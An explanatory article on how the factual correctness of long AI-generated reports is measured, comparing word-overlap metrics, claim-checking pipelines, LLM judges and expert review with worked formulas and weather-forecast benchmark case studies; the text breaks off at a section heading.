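# Measuring the factual correctness of long AI-generated reports: word overlap, claim checking, LLM judges and expert review

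## What each measure computes and how the measures are tested

Language models now draft weather forecasts, radiology findings, medical consultation notes and literature reviews. A report can contain dozens of statements, most of them right and a few wrong. Measuring factual correctness means scoring how much of the report is right, so that a developer can compare two systems or a hospital can decide whether a system is fit to use.

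Most evaluations of factual correctness use one or more of four kinds of measures. An overlap metric counts the words that a generated report shares with a reference report, which a person wrote from the same input. A claim pipeline is a program that splits a report into claims (single checkable statements), finds evidence for each claim, labels each one and adds up the labels. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text or find its errors. In expert review, people trained in the subject, such as meteorologists or radiologists, read the report. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) calls human evaluation the gold standard for almost all text generation, but also expensive, slow and hard to repeat. Developers therefore use the automatic measures day to day and use human evaluation to check whether those measures are reliable.

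### Correct according to what?

"Factually correct" has three meanings in this literature. A report can agree with a reference report, with a source document, or with the world.

In weather forecasting, the reference text can itself be wrong. In *WeatherSyn*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write city forecasts from weather maps and scored its output against expert forecasts for the same city and days. If the experts forecast snow for Tuesday but it fell on Thursday, a generated forecast of snow on Thursday would lose marks even though it was correct.

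Agreement with a source document matters most for summaries and clinical notes, which should reflect the original article or conversation. Researchers call this faithfulness or consistency, but they define it differently. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, found that one benchmark defines consistency as both agreement with the article and the absence of untrue information. Another requires only agreement with the source and does not count personal and social statements. Dai and colleagues describe a summary that adds a true fact absent from the article as "factual but not faithful". Checking the summary against the article would flag that fact as an error, but checking it against the web would not.

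When an answer has no single source to check against, as with an encyclopedia-style answer, the aim is to measure whether its statements are true. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, count a statement in a generated biography as an error when neither a Wikipedia page nor Google search results support it. In practice, this measures whether those sources support a statement, which can differ from whether it is true.

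The evidence source, the material a measure compares a report against, determines which of these meanings applies, so two papers' "factuality" scores can measure quite different things. Overlap metrics always use a reference report. A claim pipeline can use a reference report, a source document or web pages. An LLM judge uses whatever the prompt includes, and if the prompt includes no evidence, the judge relies only on what it learned in training.

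### Counting shared words

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 to score machine translation. It works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four, BLEU computes a precision:

pₙ = (n-grams of the generated text that match the reference) / (all n-grams of the generated text)

The matches are "clipped": an n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, a text consisting of "the" five times over would get five matches out of five against any reference with a single "the" in it. With clipping it gets one out of five. BLEU-4 then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

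BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the length of the generated text in words and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a two-word text would get a perfect score if both words appeared in the reference. BLEU-1, the variant in *WeatherSyn*, uses only single-word precision.

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in the following two years, for summaries. Its starting point is how much of the reference the summary recovers, so the denominator changes:

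ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that the generated text matches) / (all n-grams of the reference)

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the LCS by r gives recall and dividing it by c gives precision. The usual combined score is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to:

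ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (r + c)

Authors can report any of these as recall, precision or a weighted mix, so a bare "ROUGE" figure leaves a good deal open.

METEOR came in 2004 as a repair of BLEU. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, objected that BLEU has no recall term, and that a geometric mean drops to zero as soon as one of its parts is zero, which can make the score of a single sentence meaningless. (BLEU's designers intended it for totals over a whole test set.) METEOR first aligns the two texts word by word. It pairs identical words, then words with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer", then synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. Each word pairs with at most one other. With m matched words, precision is P = m/c and recall is R = m/r, and the two combine with nine times the weight on recall:

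Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

Word order enters through a fragmentation penalty. METEOR groups the matched words into the fewest possible chunks, where a chunk is a run of words that stand next to each other, in the same order, in both texts. Then:

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / m)³

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

In Banerjee and Lavie's example, "the president spoke to the audience" is compared with the reference "the president then spoke to the audience". All six words match, but in two chunks, so METEOR's penalty is about 0.02. The penalty reaches its maximum of 0.5, which halves the score, when no two matched words are adjacent.

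The constants in METEOR came from manual experiments in 2004 and changed in later versions, so a score is hard to interpret without the version number. Lavie and Agarwal (2007) searched for the values that best matched human ratings of English translations. To match ratings of adequacy, meaning how much of the original's content survives, they lowered the maximum penalty from 0.5 to 0.21 and the exponent from 3 to 1.

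All three metrics began in translation and summarisation, where a reference has nearly the same content as the text being tested. Celikyilmaz and colleagues report doubts about using them for other tasks, including a 2018 review by Ehud Reiter that found too little evidence to support using BLEU outside translation.

### Counting claims

An overlap score does not identify which statement went wrong. A claim pipeline does, because it labels statements one at a time. The basic quantities are:

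Claim precision = (claims in the report that the evidence supports) / (all claims in the report)

Claim recall = (expected facts that the report contains) / (all expected facts)

Claim F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*FactCorrector* (2026), a paper on repairing errors in long answers, counts a claim as supported if at least one passage in the evidence source clearly backs it. All other claims are labeled unsupported, which includes both false claims and claims the evidence doesn't address. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) separates the two by using three labels: supported, contradicted and not supported. "Not supported" was the largest group for every model and dataset tested.

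This makes absolute claim precision scores hard to interpret. Jafari and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for biographies of 183 people, checked the claims against retrieved Wikipedia passages, and got a precision of 13.3%. Zhao and colleagues asked the larger GPT-4o about a list of 183 people from the same benchmark, checked the claims against Wikipedia and then Google, and got more than 90%. Most of the gap probably comes from how much evidence each pipeline retrieved and how strictly it matched claims to passages, rather than from the difference between the models.

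Recall is harder to measure because someone has to decide which facts a good report should contain. When there is a reference report, its claims serve as the expected facts. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a paper on weather reporting, checks generated claims against the reference and reference claims against the generated report. Without a reference, some researchers fix a number K and define recall as min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims. An earlier benchmark set K to the median number of claims that a group of models produced. Jafari and colleagues object that the target then depends on the models under evaluation. The formula also gives full recall to any K supported claims, including trivial ones.

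Their own solution takes the expected facts from retrieved documents. An LLM judge rates each fact from one to five for relevance to the question and for centrality to the topic, and a formula turns the ratings into a weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the report covers divided by the total weight of all expected facts.

### What judges and experts do

The instructions to an LLM judge range from a line to several pages. Fu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried two prompts on medical imaging reports in *AgentsEval*. The short prompt asked the model to rate how similar in meaning two reports were, with no clinical guidance. The long one asked it to assess factual correctness, completeness, consistency of reasoning and clarity, identify clinical discrepancies, and reason step by step before giving a score. Many evaluators of research reports also give the judge a rubric, a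 written list of criteria to score one by one. The score also depends on which model is the judge. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges favour their own outputs and those of related models.

Experts may rate a report on a scale, choose the better of two reports, mark errors in the text, or label claims. Celikyilmaz and colleagues note that ratings of single texts can be inconsistent, and that comparing two texts sometimes produces better agreement between raters but shows only which text is better, not whether either is good. For the *Zephyrus-R1* audit, three meteorologists labelled the same 100 pairs of a claim and a report. They did not know which model had written the report, or whether the claim came from that report or from the reference.

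### One forecast, scored every way

A one-sentence reference shows where the formulas differ: "The cold front reaches Denver on Tuesday with gusts of 60 mph and heavy snow." Report A copies it but changes Tuesday to Thursday, which would send people onto the road on the wrong day. Report B rewords it with every fact right: "Heavy snow and 60 mph gusts arrive in Denver on Tuesday with the cold front." All three texts are fifteen words long, so the brevity penalty is 1.

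| | Report A (wrong day) | Report B (reworded) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Matching two-word runs | 12 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Matching three-word runs | 10 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Matching four-word runs | 8 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| **BLEU-4** | **0.80** | **0.30** |
| Longest common subsequence | 14 words | 4 words |
| **ROUGE-L** | **0.93** | **0.27** |
| METEOR chunks | 2 | 6 |
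| **METEOR** | **0.93** | **0.82** |
| Supported claims | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Claim F1** | **0.67** | **1.00** |

For BLEU-4, Report A's four fractions multiply to 0.410, whose fourth root is 0.80, and Report B's multiply to 0.0083, whose fourth root is 0.30. Changing one word breaks at most four of the four-word runs, while moving the mention of snow from the end of the sentence to the front breaks far more. The longest sequence of reference words that Report B keeps in order is "Denver on Tuesday with", which gives ROUGE-L four words out of fifteen.

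METEOR gives the two reports the closest scores because it matches words regardless of position and applies only a small penalty for differences in order. For Report B, the mean of precision and recall is 13/15, or 0.87, counting "arrive" and "reaches" as different words. The penalty for six chunks among thirteen matches lowers this by about 5%. With the 2007 adequacy settings, the two reports score 0.91 and 0.78, a wider gap. All the overlap metrics give the wrong forecast the higher score.

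The claim scores depend on how the pipeline splits the sentence into claims. The table splits the reference into three: the front reaches Denver on Tuesday; gusts hit 60 mph; heavy snow falls. Report A gives the day as Thursday, so it gets only the last two right. Many pipelines make every claim self-contained so that it can be checked on its own. Such a pipeline would write Report A's last two claims as "gusts of 60 mph hit Denver on Thursday" and "heavy snow falls in Denver on Thursday". All three of Report A's claims are then wrong, and its F1 is 0. Weights also change the score. If the day of the front's arrival counts double, Report A's recall is 0.50. The 0.67 is one of several defensible values, but none of them puts Report A ahead of Report B.

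The same reversal occurs with real reports. Fu and colleagues rewrote 100 chest CT reports in two ways, producing a heavy paraphrase that kept the medical meaning and a version that contradicted about 90% of the statements. On the findings sections, the paraphrases averaged 8.0 out of 100 on BLEU and 34.9 on METEOR, while the contradicted versions averaged 39.7 and 56.8. On the shorter impression sections, where the radiologist gives conclusions, METEOR scored the paraphrases higher, at 47.8 to 42.6, but BLEU still scored the contradicted versions higher. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) illustrates the problem with a summary of Apollo 11 that lands the astronauts on Mars but shares most of its phrases with the reference. The guide recommends scoring against several differently worded references, which would raise Report B's score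 but not lower Report A's.

### What length does to a score

Length affects each measure differently. Suppose a report stops after "The cold front reaches Denver on Tuesday." This is correct and omits the wind and snow. All its n-grams match, but the brevity penalty cuts BLEU-4 to 0.32. ROUGE-L is 0.64, and METEOR, which weights recall heavily, is 0.49. Claim recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.50, but claim precision is 1.00, so publishing precision alone would hide the omissions.

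If a report copies the reference in full and adds fifteen words that do not appear in it and make two unsupported claims, BLEU-4 drops to 0.47 and ROUGE-L to 0.67. ROUGE-L recall stays at 1.00, and METEOR falls only slightly, to 0.91. Claim precision falls to 0.60, claim recall is 1.00, and F1 is 0.75.

A single error also lowers the score less in a long report. One wrong day in an otherwise perfect copy of the reference lowers BLEU-4 by 0.20 if the reference has 15 words, but by only 0.004 if it has 600. Claim precision has the same problem, since one wrong claim in 120 leaves it at 0.99, even though a reader may act on that claim.

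Apart from the effect of the arithmetic, models also make proportionally more mistakes when they write more. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 to 500 words, changing only the requested length. Claim precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. They found that early errors had only a weak, short-lived effect on later ones. They favor the explanation that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to use less reliable ones.

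Longer answers can have higher recall but lower precision. On a set of open-ended questions, Jafari and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 8.1 claims for every expected fact and had the highest recall (44.4%) and lowest precision (28.6%) of six models. GPT-4o-mini wrote 5.2 claims per expected fact, with 42.6% recall and 38.6% precision. The researchers saw no clear trade-off among the other models, so verbosity does not explain either score well in general.

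LLM judges and experts don't score reports with a formula that others can inspect. Two careful raters who each give a long report one overall mark can weigh a single wrong date differently.

### Testing the measures

Researchers test a metric by comparing it with people, a practice known as meta-evaluation. Experts score a set of generated reports, the metric scores the same set, and a correlation coefficient summarises how well the two lists match. Three coefficients are common, all running from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the points fall on a straight line:

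r = Σ(x − x̄)(z − z̄) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(z − z̄)²)

where x is the metric's score for a report, z the expert's, and a bar marks an average. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks in place of raw scores, so a metric can rise in a curve rather than a line and still get full marks. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of reports, counts the pairs that metric and expert put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. If an expert ranks three reports 1, 2, 3 and a metric ranks them 1, 3, 2, Spearman's coefficient is 0.50 and tau is 0.33. The two are not on the same scale.

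None of the three coefficients depends on the overall level of the scores, so a metric that gives every report half the expert's mark still correlates perfectly with the expert.

Which scores researchers correlate matters more than which coefficient they use. For system-level agreement, they average each system's metric scores and expert scores over all its reports, then correlate the two sets of averages. For report-level agreement, they check whether the metric matches the experts on individual reports, which they can do in several ways. Dai and colleagues describe correlating across systems for each source text and then averaging over texts, while Banerjee and Lavie correlated across sentences within each system and then averaged over systems.

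The METEOR paper reports a much stronger correlation with human ratings for whole systems than for individual sentences. For its Chinese-to-English test, seven systems translated 920 sentences, and two people rated every translation from one to five for adequacy and fluency. At system level, the Pearson correlation with the human ratings was 0.817 for BLEU, 0.941 for plain word recall and 0.964 for METEOR. At sentence level, METEOR's correlation was only 0.331, and 0.347 on the Arabic data. Averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels out the metric's errors as long as they do not favour one system. The 0.964 is also based on only seven data points, one for each system. A metric with these figures can help a developer pick the better system, but it is a weak guide to whether a particular translation is good.

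The newer *Zephyrus-R1* compares LLM judges with one another. Three open-weight models, GPT-OSS, Gemma and Mistral, scored 2,955 weather reports from 15 systems. On individual reports, the Spearman correlation between two judges' claim F1 scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. The judges agreed more on the ranking of the 15 systems, where Kendall's tau ranged from 0.71 to 0.85, even though tau is usually lower than Spearman's coefficient on the same data. They differed widely in how many of the generated claims they found supported. On the same reports, GPT-OSS found support for 15% of the claims and Gemma for 58%.

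Labels such as "supported" and "unsupported" need a different statistic. The simplest is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but raters can agree by luck, especially when one label dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₐ − P꜀) / (1 − P꜀)

Pₐ is the observed share of agreement. P꜀ is the share expected by chance, calculated by multiplying the two raters' frequencies of using each label and adding up the products. Suppose two experts label 100 claims, each marks 90 as supported, and they agree on 86. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.22. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha lets some disagreements count more than others. Three annotators hired by Zhao and colleagues to check 786 biographical facts reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, which is good by the standards of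 this field.

Disagreement among human raters limits how closely any metric can match their ratings. METEOR's sentence-level correlation with human ratings on the Arabic data rose from 0.347 to 0.403, with no change to METEOR, when Banerjee and Lavie used ratings that another group had normalised to reduce rater noise. Few papers let readers account for this effect. Celikyilmaz and colleagues cite a review of 135 text-generation papers in which only 18% reported any agreement analysis, and the agreement they reported was usually low.

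Some tests don't need expert scores. The researcher plants an error in a correct text and checks whether the metric scores the damaged version lower than the original, or than a correct paraphrase. The two Denver reports are a small test of this kind, and all three overlap metrics fail it. The results are easy to interpret because the researcher knows which version is wrong, but planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

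However a measure is tested, the result may not hold for other kinds of text. Dai and colleagues found that most widely used meta-evaluation benchmarks draw on news articles. They cite a 2024 comparison in which automatic faithfulness metrics had Spearman correlations with human judgments of 0.45 to 0.59 on news, but close to zero (−0.03 to 0.11) on biomedical text.

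## Weather forecast reports scored by five methods

Offices of the US National Weather Service publish discussions of the coming weather several times a day, which gives researchers a large supply of expert reference reports. Zheng and colleagues collected synopses from these discussions for 31 cities. Their model, WeatherSyn, takes twelve maps of current conditions around a city and writes a forecast for the next four days. They tested eleven systems, including three versions of WeatherSyn, on 1,292 forecasts from 2022. They scored the output with overlap metrics, with a claim-checking pipeline, and with the same pipeline after human corrections. LLM judges and then experts ranked the systems on a random sample of 144 forecasts.

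### Eighteen kinds of claim

Zheng and colleagues had experts fix the possible claims in advance, whereas most claim pipelines let a model write out whatever claims it finds. Temperature can be hot, cool or moderate; wind, strong or light; air, dry or moist; a front, cold or warm; and pressure, high or low. The winds aloft can form a ridge, which usually brings settled weather, or a trough, which usually brings unsettled weather. Flow at the coast can be onshore or offshore. The last group, events, covers precipitation, snow and storms. The open-weight model Qwen-2.5-72B extracts the categories from each day of a forecast, and a generated claim counts as correct if the reference has the same category on the same day.

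One of the paper's sample forecasts is for Great Falls, Montana, in June 2022. The reference describes a warm, dry Wednesday under high pressure, a cold front with showers and thunderstorms on Thursday, and cooler weather on Friday and Saturday. By a hand count, it makes eight claims. GPT-5-Nano forecast moist air, high pressure and moderate temperatures, then light rain from a warm front, then two moderate, dry days. Two of its nine claims match the reference, Wednesday's high pressure and Thursday's rain, which gives an F1 of 0.24. WeatherSyn's forecast contains all eight reference claims.

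GPT-5-Nano's sentence for Thursday was "Light precipitation possible as a warm front slides through." It shares only the words "as", "a", "front" and "through" with the reference. An overlap metric that matches exact words therefore gives credit for the front, even though it is the wrong kind of front, and none for the rain, because the forecaster wrote "showers and thunderstorms".

The categories are coarse, though. They leave out amounts, places and time of day, so two inches of snow and twenty inches count as the same claim. In several samples, GPT-5-Nano added temperatures in degrees that were not in the reference, but no category covers them, so they can't count as errors. The list of example phrases also puts "windy" and "breezy to windy" under light wind. The extracting model is told to go by meaning and may override the list, but a forecaster would probably not have classified the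 phrases that way.

To check the extraction, annotators with domain training reviewed and corrected Qwen's output for all 1,292 reference reports. Qwen's F1 against the corrected labels was 94%. It would probably have been lower if the annotators had labelled the reports from scratch, because people who correct a draft tend to leave borderline choices alone. For the generated forecasts, Zheng and colleagues ran a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, and had people settle the cases where the two models disagreed. This changed no system's score by more than 0.01, but it could not catch sentences that both models misread in the same way.

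Every system's prompt listed the aspects (temperature, wind and so on) that the reference discussed on each day. With this hint, 94% of the aspects matched the reference's, compared with only 16% when the hint was left out of both training and testing. The hint makes the systems comparable, but it spares them a hard part of a forecaster's job, deciding what matters that day. The systems mostly had to choose the right category within a given aspect, and wind had only two categories. Seven of the eleven systems scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on wind, about what random guessing would score.

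Cold fronts make up 81% of the frontal claims, so a model that always forecasts one would score well on plain accuracy. Zheng and colleagues therefore compute precision and recall for each category and take a weighted average. Their main text describes weights proportional to each category's frequency, but the formula in their appendix divides by frequency, so rare categories count more. A model that always forecasts a cold front would get an F1 of 0.72 on fronts with the main-text weights and 0.17 with the appendix formula. No system scored above 0.48 on fronts, which suggests that Zheng and colleagues used the appendix formula.

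### Where the five scores part ways

The table lists eight of the eleven systems. Its last two columns show how often the judges and the experts, respectively, ranked each system first for factual consistency.

| System | BLEU-1 | METEOR | Claim F1, automatic | Claim F1, corrected | Ranked first by LLM judges | Ranked first by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherQA | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1% | 1% |
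| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 1% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 24% | 29% |
| WeatherSyn | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 11% | 11% |
| WeatherSyn-RFT | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 16% | 17% |
| WeatherSyn-DPO | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 33% | 29% |

WeatherQA here is a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which Zheng and colleagues trained on an earlier public dataset about severe weather. It still could not write a report, so they trained it further on 100 of their own forecasts. Its BLEU-1 score was about twice Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, 0.19 against 0.09, but its claim F1 after human correction was only 0.36, against 0.50 for Claude and 0.48 for GPT-5-Nano. The 100 examples were apparently enough to teach it the typical wording of such forecasts. Zheng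 and colleagues conclude that overlap metrics are inadequate for open-ended weather reports.

The reversal is less consistent than their summary, which says the open models do better on overlap than the closed ones. GPT-4.1-Mini scores slightly higher than WeatherQA on BLEU-1, and Claude scores higher than WeatherQA on METEOR. Length may explain why Claude does well on METEOR but not on BLEU-1, since a wordy forecast tends to score lower on BLEU-1 and higher on METEOR, which favours recall.

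The expert rankings cannot settle this dispute, because the experts ranked WeatherQA and Claude first on 1% of the forecasts each. A first-place share doesn't reflect lower rankings, so a system that came second every time would score zero.

The comparison between Gemini 3 Pro and the basic version of WeatherSyn is more informative because the metrics disagree. Basic WeatherSyn scores higher on all the overlap metrics, for instance 0.43 to 0.37 on BLEU-1, while Gemini has the higher claim F1, 0.60 to 0.55. The experts ranked Gemini first on 29% of forecasts and basic WeatherSyn first on 11%. Zheng and colleagues also trained a version called WeatherSyn-RFT on extra rewordings that kept the facts. Its overlap scores are identical to the basic version's, but it has a higher claim F1 (0.59 against 0.55) and more first places (17% against 11%). In both comparisons, the experts more often ranked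 first the system with the higher claim F1.

WeatherSyn-RFT and WeatherSyn-DPO have equal claim F1 scores, but the experts placed DPO first far more often. The DPO version was trained further to prefer forecasts with high claim F1, so one might have expected its gain to appear in that score first. The experts may have noticed something that the eighteen categories don't cover. Alternatively, the three similar WeatherSyn versions may have split the first places, so that a small edge for one produced a large gap in shares.

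The last two columns resemble each other partly because the experts started from the LLM judges' rankings, which limits how much the columns can confirm each other. Four LLM judges (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-Chat) ranked the forecasts against the reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also contestants, but the judges put each of them first only 2% of the time, so self-preference had little visible effect. Three experts then checked the rankings using the reference, changed the first places they thought wrong and left the rest alone. Their changes turned DPO's 33% to 24% lead over Gemini 3 Pro into a tie. Zheng and colleagues write that WeatherSyn outperforms every baseline on every metric, but their own figures for Gemini contradict this. They do not report how often the three experts disagreed.

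### Why an old forecast can score well

If word overlap mostly rewards sounding like a forecaster, a real forecast for the wrong day should score well. Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal (2026) tested this in *SynopticBench*. They paired 1,367,041 forecast discussions from 117 Weather Service offices with maps from the US government's main global weather model, and asked vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to write the discussion for a marked area of the map. They kept only reference sentences about large-scale pressure systems, fronts and temperature for roughly the next two days.

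Higgins and colleagues' baselines included Gemini 3.1 Pro with no special training and a LLaMA model that received no map. A third, which they call climatology, picks a random discussion that the same office issued in the same month of an earlier year. The table compares these with the best of the four open models they fine-tuned (trained further) on the Weather Service texts. The last two columns show scores on their own metric, SPACE.

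| System | ROUGE-L | METEOR | LLM judge | SPACE, one office | SPACE, all offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.070 | 0.146 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 0.168 | 0.160 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Random old discussion | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B without the map | 0.110 | 0.150 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

Gemini has the lowest ROUGE-L of all twelve systems and the highest score from the LLM judge. The random old discussion has the best METEOR and more than twice Gemini's ROUGE-L. (The paper's text also gives Gemini the lowest METEOR, but its results put Gemini fourth of twelve.)

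Higgins and colleagues suggest that office style raises the old discussions' scores. A Weather Service office covers the same area every day, so its forecasters name the same valleys and counties, reuse stock phrases and, in a given month, describe the same kinds of weather. An old discussion from the same office and month therefore shares this language with today's, whatever the day's weather. An overlap metric counts each shared word equally, so place names and stock phrases can outweigh the few words that carry the forecast, such as "ridge" or "trough". In this experiment, Gemini had not been trained on a particular office's texts and wrote in its own style.

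That explains why overlap is a poor guide here, but it doesn't show that Gemini's discussions were the most accurate. The evidence for that comes from an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to score from 0 to 1 how well a discussion captured the large-scale weather features in the reference. A score of 0.25 means major errors or missing critical features, and 0.75 means mostly accurate.

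Higgins and colleagues report no comparison between this judge and human forecasters, and they call for expert evaluation in their conclusion. A comparison would help because the judge and the top-scoring model come from the same family, and there is evidence elsewhere that LLM judges favour models from their own family. The judge also barely separates two of the four fine-tuned models from text produced without information about the day's weather. Those two models, which were given the map, score 0.24 and 0.25, while a random old discussion scores 0.24 and a model that was not given the map scores 0.26. Gemini scores 0.42, well above all of these.

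### Highs and lows in the right place

SPACE (Synoptic Phenomena Alignment and Coverage Evaluation) is the authors' attempt at a score with some meteorology in it. For pressure systems it works as follows:

1. A program searches both texts for "low pressure", "high pressure", "trough" and "ridge", and attaches each to the places named after it in the sentence. It treats a trough as a low and a ridge as a high.
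2. It compares places by means of a three-level tree of North American locations, so that a trough over the Denver area can match a trough over Colorado.
3. A system in one text matches a system in the other if both are highs or both are lows and their places are related.

Two quantities come out of the matches:

Match score = 1 − |share of lows among the matched systems in the generated text − the same share in the reference|

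Coverage = matched systems / all systems mentioned in either text

SPACE is the match score multiplied by the coverage. In one of the paper's examples, two mentions, both highs, match and two do not. The match score is 1 and the coverage is 0.5, so SPACE is 0.5.

Two cases show the advantage of SPACE over word-overlap metrics. For Tucson, Arizona, the forecasters and the model both described high pressure over the Southwest, and the SPACE score was 1. For Columbia, South Carolina, the forecasters described a ridge and the model described a trough, and the score was 0. The overlap metrics did not clearly separate the two cases. The Columbia text also mentioned an inch of snow that the map could not have shown. SPACE ignored this because it scores one kind of phenomenon at a time.

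Fine-tuning improved the scores of all four open models on both SPACE and the LLM judge when each discussion was scored separately. The judge scored Gemini far ahead, but Gemini's SPACE score for a single office was below those of all four fine-tuned models and level with that of the random old discussion. On a version of SPACE for fronts and temperature, Gemini scored only 0.04, while the fine-tuned models scored 0.17 to 0.19.

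Either measure could be wrong. SPACE matches fixed terms, so a correct statement in other words ("an upper low") gets no credit, and models fine-tuned on Weather Service text have learned the expected terms. House style may therefore raise their SPACE scores a little too. Higgins and colleagues also used SPACE on held-out data to decide when to stop the fine-tuning, which favours those models on SPACE.

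Pooling the discussions of all 117 offices for the same forecast time raises every system's SPACE score. Almost every high or low can then be matched to one somewhere on the continent, and coverage is above 92% for every system. The random old discussions score highest, at 0.68. Higgins and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models capture the whole weather pattern poorly. It could equally mean that describing typical weather for the month makes it too easy to get a high pooled score.

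### Claims on which the reference is silent

*Zephyrus* (Varambally, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) scores weather discussions written by AI agents that can query weather data and run forecasting tools. Its "discussion score" uses claims that an LLM extracts from the text, so it is not limited to SPACE's fixed terms or WeatherSyn's eighteen categories. The LLM labels each claim in the generated report as supported or refuted by the reference, or as neutral if the reference has nothing material on the subject. It then checks the reference's claims against the generated report in the same way.

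The model gives each claim a probability for each label. If a generated claim has a 0.7 chance of being supported, 0.1 of being refuted and 0.2 of being neutral, it adds 0.7 to the numerator of precision and 0.8 to the denominator. Generated claims with a neutral probability of 0.5 or more are excluded. Recall is the average probability of support over the reference's claims, and the discussion score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Varambally and colleagues count a report as correct if it scores above 0.5. Their best agent, using GPT-5.2, averaged 0.43 on discussions for the continental United States and 0.27 over all report tasks, which include three-month global outlooks.

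*Zephyrus-R1*, the follow-up, keeps the design but uses plain labels in place of probabilities:

Precision = supported claims / (supported claims + refuted claims)

Recall = reference claims that the report supports / all reference claims

This differs from the usual claim precision, which divides by all the claims in the report. A forecaster's discussion leaves out most of what the data show, so an agent with access to the data will often mention something true that the forecaster skipped. Counting these claims as errors would penalize useful detail.

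This version of precision can miss made-up claims because it leaves out any claim the reference does not address. Suppose a report makes ten claims, of which the reference supports three, contradicts one and does not address six. Its precision is 3/4, or 0.75, while the usual formula, which divides by all ten claims, would give 0.30. The precision stays at 0.75 even if all six unaddressed claims are made up and the model makes up ten more on subjects the reference never covers. Recall does not catch them either, because it measures only how much of the reference's content appears in the report.

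*Zephyrus-R1* pairs this score with a six-part rubric under which the judge should mark down unsupported additions, invented timing and false precision. The rubric covers some of what the score misses, but it relies on the judge's overall impression. GPT-5.2 wrote and revised the rubric until it separated faithful paraphrases of real discussions from versions with claims removed or with claims added from another day's report. This tests the rubric on errors introduced on purpose, and the agents may make different ones.

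The definition of "supported" is also loose. A claim counts as supported if any statement in the other text "directionally agrees" with it, so a forecast of 70 mm of rain can pass because the other text mentions heavy rain.

Three LLM judges labelled the same sample report from the paper, which shows the effect of these choices. The counts below come from their published labels.

| | GPT-OSS | Gemma | Mistral |
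|---|---|---|---|
| Claims found in the report | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| Supported | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Refuted | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Neutral | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| **Precision without neutral claims** | **0.80** | **0.89** | **0.57** |
| Precision over all claims | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

Leaving out the neutral claims narrows the gap between the judges, since much of their disagreement is about how much evidence counts as support. For example, Gemma counted a claim about rain and snow in the Pacific Northwest and northern Rockies as supported because the reference mentioned light snow in the northern Rockies, although the reference forecast dry weather for most of the West.

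The report's worst mistake was to call the Southeast and much of the South stable and largely dry, when the reference warned of severe weather there. All three judges marked that sentence as refuted. The report's closing sentence correctly described storms on the Plains but repeated the error by predicting "warm, ridge-dominated weather" for the South. GPT-OSS and Gemma treated the whole sentence as one claim and passed it, while Mistral split it and marked the last part as refuted. Two of the three judges scored the report at 0.80 or more, although it would have badly misled a reader in Georgia.

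A claim scored as "refuted" can still be correct. The forecasting tool in this experiment gave the agent the weather as later reconstructed from observations, so that errors in a numerical forecast would not affect the test. The human forecasters wrote their discussions before the weather occurred. When a forecaster was wrong and the agent reported what happened, the score counts against the agent.

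### Three meteorologists and a hundred claims

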